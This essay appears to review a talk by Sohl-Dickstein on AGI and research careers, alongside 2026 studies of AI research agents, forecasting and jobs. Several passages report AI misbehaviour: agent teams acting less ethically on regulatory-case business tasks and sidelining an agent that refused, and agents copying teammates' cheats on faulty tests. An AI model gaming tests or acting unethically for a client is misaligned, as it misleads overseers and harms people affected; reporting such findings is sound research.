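By late 2026 AI had become good at one part of safety research, fixing known faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on a single chip, read one another's results and tried again for up to 48 hours. For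 comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on their own ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. That imbalance less easily explains a second finding, that the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. A student who planned to spend 2027 reducing sycophancy scores on public benchmarks would fail the bitter lesson test, even though safety is on the list.

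Judging what is worth doing has proved harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With a margin of error of about ten points, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers' judgments are also an uncertain standard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed their disagreements, and the 92 pairs are ones on which they ended up with strong opinions. The test measures whether a model agrees with the experts, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they preferred would have worked.

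*IdeaTaste* (2026) gets closer to that by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same field went on to publish in 2026. AI agents wrote the proposals after reading the field's literature up to the end of 2025. They were better at finding the directions that the field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This weakness in AI's more unusual ideas is some support for telling people to be weirder.

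Chen's agents, by contrast, were very good at concrete approaches, probably because they had a score to improve and could run 150 experiments, while the agents in *IdeaTaste* had to get their approaches right without testing them. If so, the human advantage in 2026 lay in problems that nobody yet knew how to score, and in working out how to score them. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. OpenAI reported that its researchers were working in a similar way by September, with agents carrying out well-defined tasks while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

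His tip about interacting agents has held up best. He was already working on the subject when he spoke at MIT, and the results came out in April 2026. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve business tasks. Ten of the tasks came from real cases in which US regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. The teams served the client's goals better but behaved less ethically, partly because when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

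In November, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed that cheating can spread from one agent to another. The agents had programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When working alone, 7% of them cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, a third of the agents who saw those cheats copied them. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

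Tests of one agent at a time would have missed most of this, so the question was important. The study also has only one author, Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School. That makes it close to the kind of project the rubric favours, but the field is getting crowded, since Vaid cites three other studies from 2026 that had already found this kind of cheating passing between agents.

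## What does he advise about careers, and does the case for taking risks hold?

The talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years. Later in the same conversation, the student talked about finishing the PhD in another couple of years, taking a postdoc and then seeing which faculty jobs were open. Sohl-Dickstein told the MIT audience that "you need to have your whole brain believe it," and objected to believing one thing over beers and another when planning your life.

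The student's two statements are compatible, though. A three-year timeline is normally a median, so it leaves an even chance that AGI comes later, perhaps much later. In those cases the PhD is worth having, and it takes only two more years. But the student should worry that someone who had never heard of AGI would have made the same plan. The faculty job would start around 2030 and tenure would come in the mid-2030s, so most of the reward would come well after the student expects everything to change. One check is to ask whether the plan would be the same if AGI were thirty years away. If so, the forecast has not influenced the plan.

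Sohl-Dickstein has a slide of questions for anyone wondering whether to stay in academia. He asks what they are optimising for (love of science, fame, money, good colleagues, doing good), what their best alternative is, and how much influence over the future each option would give them. He also asks whether they would do something different if this were their last job, and whether they are in "a holding pattern for a future career". The last question is the hardest for a postdoc, since the position is more or less designed as preparation for a later job.

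His own answer is to work in industry. His reasons are more leverage on the future, better access to cutting-edge problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. These reasons apply much better to a handful of leading AI companies than to industry in general, and most students won't get an offer from one of those companies. He advises those who stay in academia to do something they can't do elsewhere. One example would be testing a company's claims about its own models, which its employees can't do independently.

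### Is there really no safe option?

Sohl-Dickstein observes that people often pick a path that excites them a little less because they are more confident of succeeding at it. He thinks AGI makes this a poor tradeoff because it puts every career at some unavoidable risk, so a person who plays it safe gives up reward for little safety. His last slide concludes that "there is no safe option" and advises people to "try for the best option."

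The unavoidable risk may well be real, but the advice doesn't follow from it. Suppose a student can choose a safe path with a 90% chance of a reward worth 10, or a bold one with a 30% chance of a reward worth 25. On average the safe path is worth 9 and the bold one 7.5. If there is also a 50% chance that AI ruins her career whichever she picks, both values halve. The safe path is still better on average, and still three times as likely to succeed.

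The bold path overtakes the safe one only if AI reduces the safe path's value more. Suppose AI halves the value of the safe path, whose rewards come late, from 9 to 4.5, and cuts the value of the bold path by only a tenth, from 7.5 to 6.75. The bold path is then worth more. With these starting values, that holds whenever the fraction of its value the safe path keeps is less than five-sixths of the fraction the bold path keeps.

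Delay is the most likely cause of such a difference. Suppose that any reward she hasn't yet collected has a 20% chance each year of becoming worthless because of AI. A reward two years away then has a 64% chance of keeping its value, compared with 11% for a reward ten years away.

| What AI does | Safe path | Bold path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 | 7.5 |
| Ruins either path, with a 50% chance | 4.5 | 3.75 |
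| Halves the safe path, takes a tenth off the bold one | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 20% risk a year; safe path pays in ten years, bold one in two | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% risk a year; both pay in two years | 5.8 | 4.8 |

In the last row, the safe path is ahead again. The argument therefore favours rewards that come soon, and big ones only if they also come soon. A student who takes it seriously might do better with a dull job that starts next year than with an ambitious ten-year project.

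Some safe careers are also less exposed to AI than the risky ones. Sohl-Dickstein himself said at MIT that there may still be tenured professors "for centuries". Someone who left a year before tenure would give up the chance at one of the few jobs that are hard to lose, whereas a startup can lose its market the day an AI company releases a new model.

These sums treat a reward of 20 as twice as good as a reward of 10. That may be right for contributions to science, where one person's failure is offset by someone else's success. It is wrong for the student's own income, because the first half pays for necessities such as rent and so matters more than the second. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk* (1996), Christian Gollier and John Pratt showed that an unavoidable risk that brings no gain on average makes people who value income this way more cautious about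 other, independent risks, under conditions that many standard models of preferences meet.

Suppose someone has savings of 10 and values every doubling of her money equally, so she prefers the option with the higher geometric mean. She is offered a bet with an even chance of winning 7 or losing 4. It would leave her with 17 or 6, which have a geometric mean of √(17 × 6), or 10.1. That is more than 10, so she accepts. Now suppose that a separate coin toss, which she can't avoid, will add 3 to her savings or remove 3. If she refuses the bet, the geometric mean is √(13 × 7), or 9.5. If she accepts, she ends up with 20, 14, 9 or 3, and the geometric mean is 9.3. She should now refuse, because she might lose 4 when she has only 7 left.

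AGI is not much like that coin toss, so the theorem doesn't refute Sohl-Dickstein. If AGI would make her equally rich, or kill her, whatever career she had chosen, she can ignore those outcomes and choose as if it weren't coming. But that gives her no reason to be bolder. Sohl-Dickstein says that going for what you most want is probably good advice regardless of AGI, and it may be easier to defend for reasons that don't depend on AGI.

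### Small choices, early on

He also urges ambition because he thinks individuals can do a great deal to change how AI turns out. He calls the idea that it is beyond their control "utterly false". He argues that small choices made early in a period of exponential growth can have enormous consequences. In 1980 two scientists proposed a standard protocol for email, and today people can email each other whichever service they use. Nobody did the same for chat until about a decade later, and chat users are still divided among apps that don't connect. George Gey freely shared HeLa cells, the first immortal human cell line, and transformed biology. But the cells had been taken from a cancer patient without her permission, so the same early choices also left the field on what Sohl-Dickstein calls a shaky foundation.

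He thinks AI researchers make choices of this kind when they pick a problem or an employer, decide whether to call a model's behaviour a capability or a risk, or choose a design whose workings people can inspect. He wants them to help in a way they will be proud to tell their grandchildren about after retiring to a "villa in the Dyson swarm" (a cloud of solar collectors around a star).

To show that it is still early, he says there are clear paths to 10,000 times the compute "that we are currently using for AI". Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) gives the same figure, but it compares a feasible training run in 2030 with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and models had already grown a good deal by the time he spoke. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a month after the MIT talk, projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models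 at the time of publication. This agrees with the 2024 report's growth rate of about fourfold a year, which over five years gives 4⁵, or 1,024.

He was therefore off by a factor of about ten, but that hardly matters, because a thousandfold increase would still make 2025 look flat on a linear scale. However, every point on an exponential curve looks flat from five years later, so nobody can infer from the flatness that they are early.

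Exponential growth alone doesn't magnify a small change, either. If somebody makes the world's largest training run 1% bigger today and the growth rate stays the same, the largest run in 2030 will also be 1% bigger. At fourfold growth a year, every later milestone arrives less than three days sooner. The email standard mattered because switching became too difficult once millions of people used it, so the first choice lasted. People can have that kind of influence over AI by writing a law, a technical standard or a safety practice that others will copy, but usually not by solving one more research problem. Sohl-Dickstein comes close to this distinction when he recommends projects that "shift the trajectory" over ones that cause a transient change.

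He also picked his examples knowing how they had turned out. His slides mention the introduction of rabbits to Australia, but people had taken rabbits there many times since 1788 before a release in 1859 started the plague. Nobody could have known in advance which release would matter. Other choices made less difference than they seem to have. Jon Kleinberg published a method of ranking web pages by their links at about the same time as PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, so PageRank does poorly on Sohl-Dickstein's own redundancy test. Leaded petrol is his best example, because a small group of people chose lead even though ethanol would also have stopped engines from knocking and public health experts warned about lead in the 1920s.

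Sohl-Dickstein's view that AI's abilities are predictable but its uses are wide open can be defended, though it seems inconsistent. Several companies are racing to build more capable models, so one researcher who joins or leaves hardly changes when those models arrive. Far fewer people are working on the rules for AI, so one person can make more difference there. This defence supports his advice to go into government better than it supports his claim that everyone in the room had immense leverage.

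### Planning around a date that moves

Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, starts from a similar forecast but thinks few people have much influence. His December 2024 post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, lists the important players, such as the leaders of AI companies, their safety researchers and the US government. He leaves out the wider AI safety community because outsiders without money, connections or other capital "just won't have that much leverage over what happens". He tells outside researchers to multiply the importance of a research direction by the chance that an AI company will actually use the results.

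One reader asked how he could believe he had any influence if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that a short deadline may make the problem harder to affect, but it also means less total effort will go into it, so each extra person adds proportionally more. Even people inside the companies seem to want outside help. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort on technical and governance tools.

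Jurkovic's case for haste is better than Sohl-Dickstein's case for risk because it is an argument against delay. Jurkovic says that someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant company to get the credentials for an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now. He is also more careful about the downsides. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a good time, perhaps the last, "to go all in", while Jurkovic warns against working many more hours or neglecting one's health, since people will need good judgment most when events speed up.

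His own changing forecast shows how hard it is to plan around a date. When he wrote the post, his median for AGI was 2027. By February 2026, he had moved it to the end of 2029, according to a note then at the top of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. His predictions for 2025 had been slightly too bullish, and AI had affected the world less than he expected, but he still stood by the advice. In November, he moved the median back to around the end of 2027, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A student who dropped out in December 2024 because of the original 2027 forecast might have regretted it by February 2026 and felt vindicated by November.

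Other forecasters, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacted to METR's estimate in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they reacted too quickly. He points out that the estimate covers the automation of AI research and does not establish whether AI that excels at this will soon excel at everything else.

The latest advice has a much shorter horizon. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) tells most nontechnical people in AI safety to switch to campaigns that could slow or pause AI development within six to twelve months. Few people could build a career around that, and a doctoral student couldn't finish a typical project in that time.

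A writer on AI risk who posts as TsviBT argues for the opposite correction in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He gave AGI only a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years, and AI's progress since then counts heavily against those odds. But his main argument works even if the consensus on short timelines is correct. Suppose a thousand researchers each give AGI an 80% chance of arriving within a decade and pick the project that looks best on that assumption. None prepares for the other 20%. Funders make the same choice, so people stop proposing slow projects, and funders see no good ones to support.

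TsviBT advises people who can't help if AGI comes in five years to work on something that would help if it comes in twenty or fifty. Many young scientists are in that position, and the advice gives the student who plans on a faculty career a better reason for that plan than habit. It also makes the choice depend less on the forecast, which can change surprisingly easily. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), TsviBT debates Abram Demski, who puts about even odds on runaway self-improving AI by 2029. Demski admits that his timeline has shifted between a few years and decades depending on which colleagues he talked to last.

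### Jobs, including academic ones

An MIT listener said that companies were hardly hiring software developers any more and that models had already more or less replaced master's students. Sohl-Dickstein broadly agreed. He expects AI to take over tasks across many jobs at once, rather than eliminate one occupation after another. He predicts that the value of the top few per cent in any field will go "through the roof" for a period, because AI lets them do so much more, "before demand drops to almost nothing".

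Something similar happened to horses. Railways increased demand for them at first, because goods still needed hauling to and from the station, and demand collapsed only when cars and tractors could do that work too. Sohl-Dickstein compares AI tools to the first cars, so a student might reasonably wonder whether AI will help her, as cars helped drivers, or replace her, as they replaced horses. Unlike horses, though, people can retrain, own shares and vote.

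According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their work, Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and expect controlling it to become a growing part of most jobs. On this view, a scientist could keep her job as AI becomes more capable, because she would spend more of her day directing and checking it. However, they don't apply the argument to superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. In his keynote, Narayanan likewise defends the framework of AI as Normal Technology only "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Sohl-Dickstein expects roughly that discontinuity, so much of their disagreement about careers is about how capable AI will become.

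If jobs do disappear, he favours a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that models generate, with the money going to the public. He said that if only one company gave away its profits, it would soon stop being a leading company. He would exempt the tokens in which a model reasons before answering, because taxing them would encourage companies to compress the reasoning until nobody could read it. The exemption would create a loophole, since companies could shift work from the taxed answer into the untaxed reasoning.

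Money wouldn't replace everything a scientist gets from the job. Sohl-Dickstein expects to need a source of self-worth other than novel research, and he worries about what to teach his two children. It comforts him that most people value themselves without doing research.

Academic jobs may survive in name but change in purpose. Sohl-Dickstein told the MIT audience that if a job consists of thinking thoughts that nobody has had before, and a machine can produce better ones on request, then the reason for the job "has to be a little different". Teaching may not provide that new reason, because he thinks AI can now give every student on the planet a personal tutor.

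Hiring could change well before then. If AI makes papers much quicker to write, a long publication list will be weaker evidence of ability, and committees might start testing how well candidates understand their best papers. That would support his view that the conventional path is riskier than it looks. But it would also reward students for understanding a few things thoroughly, which is hard to do quickly.
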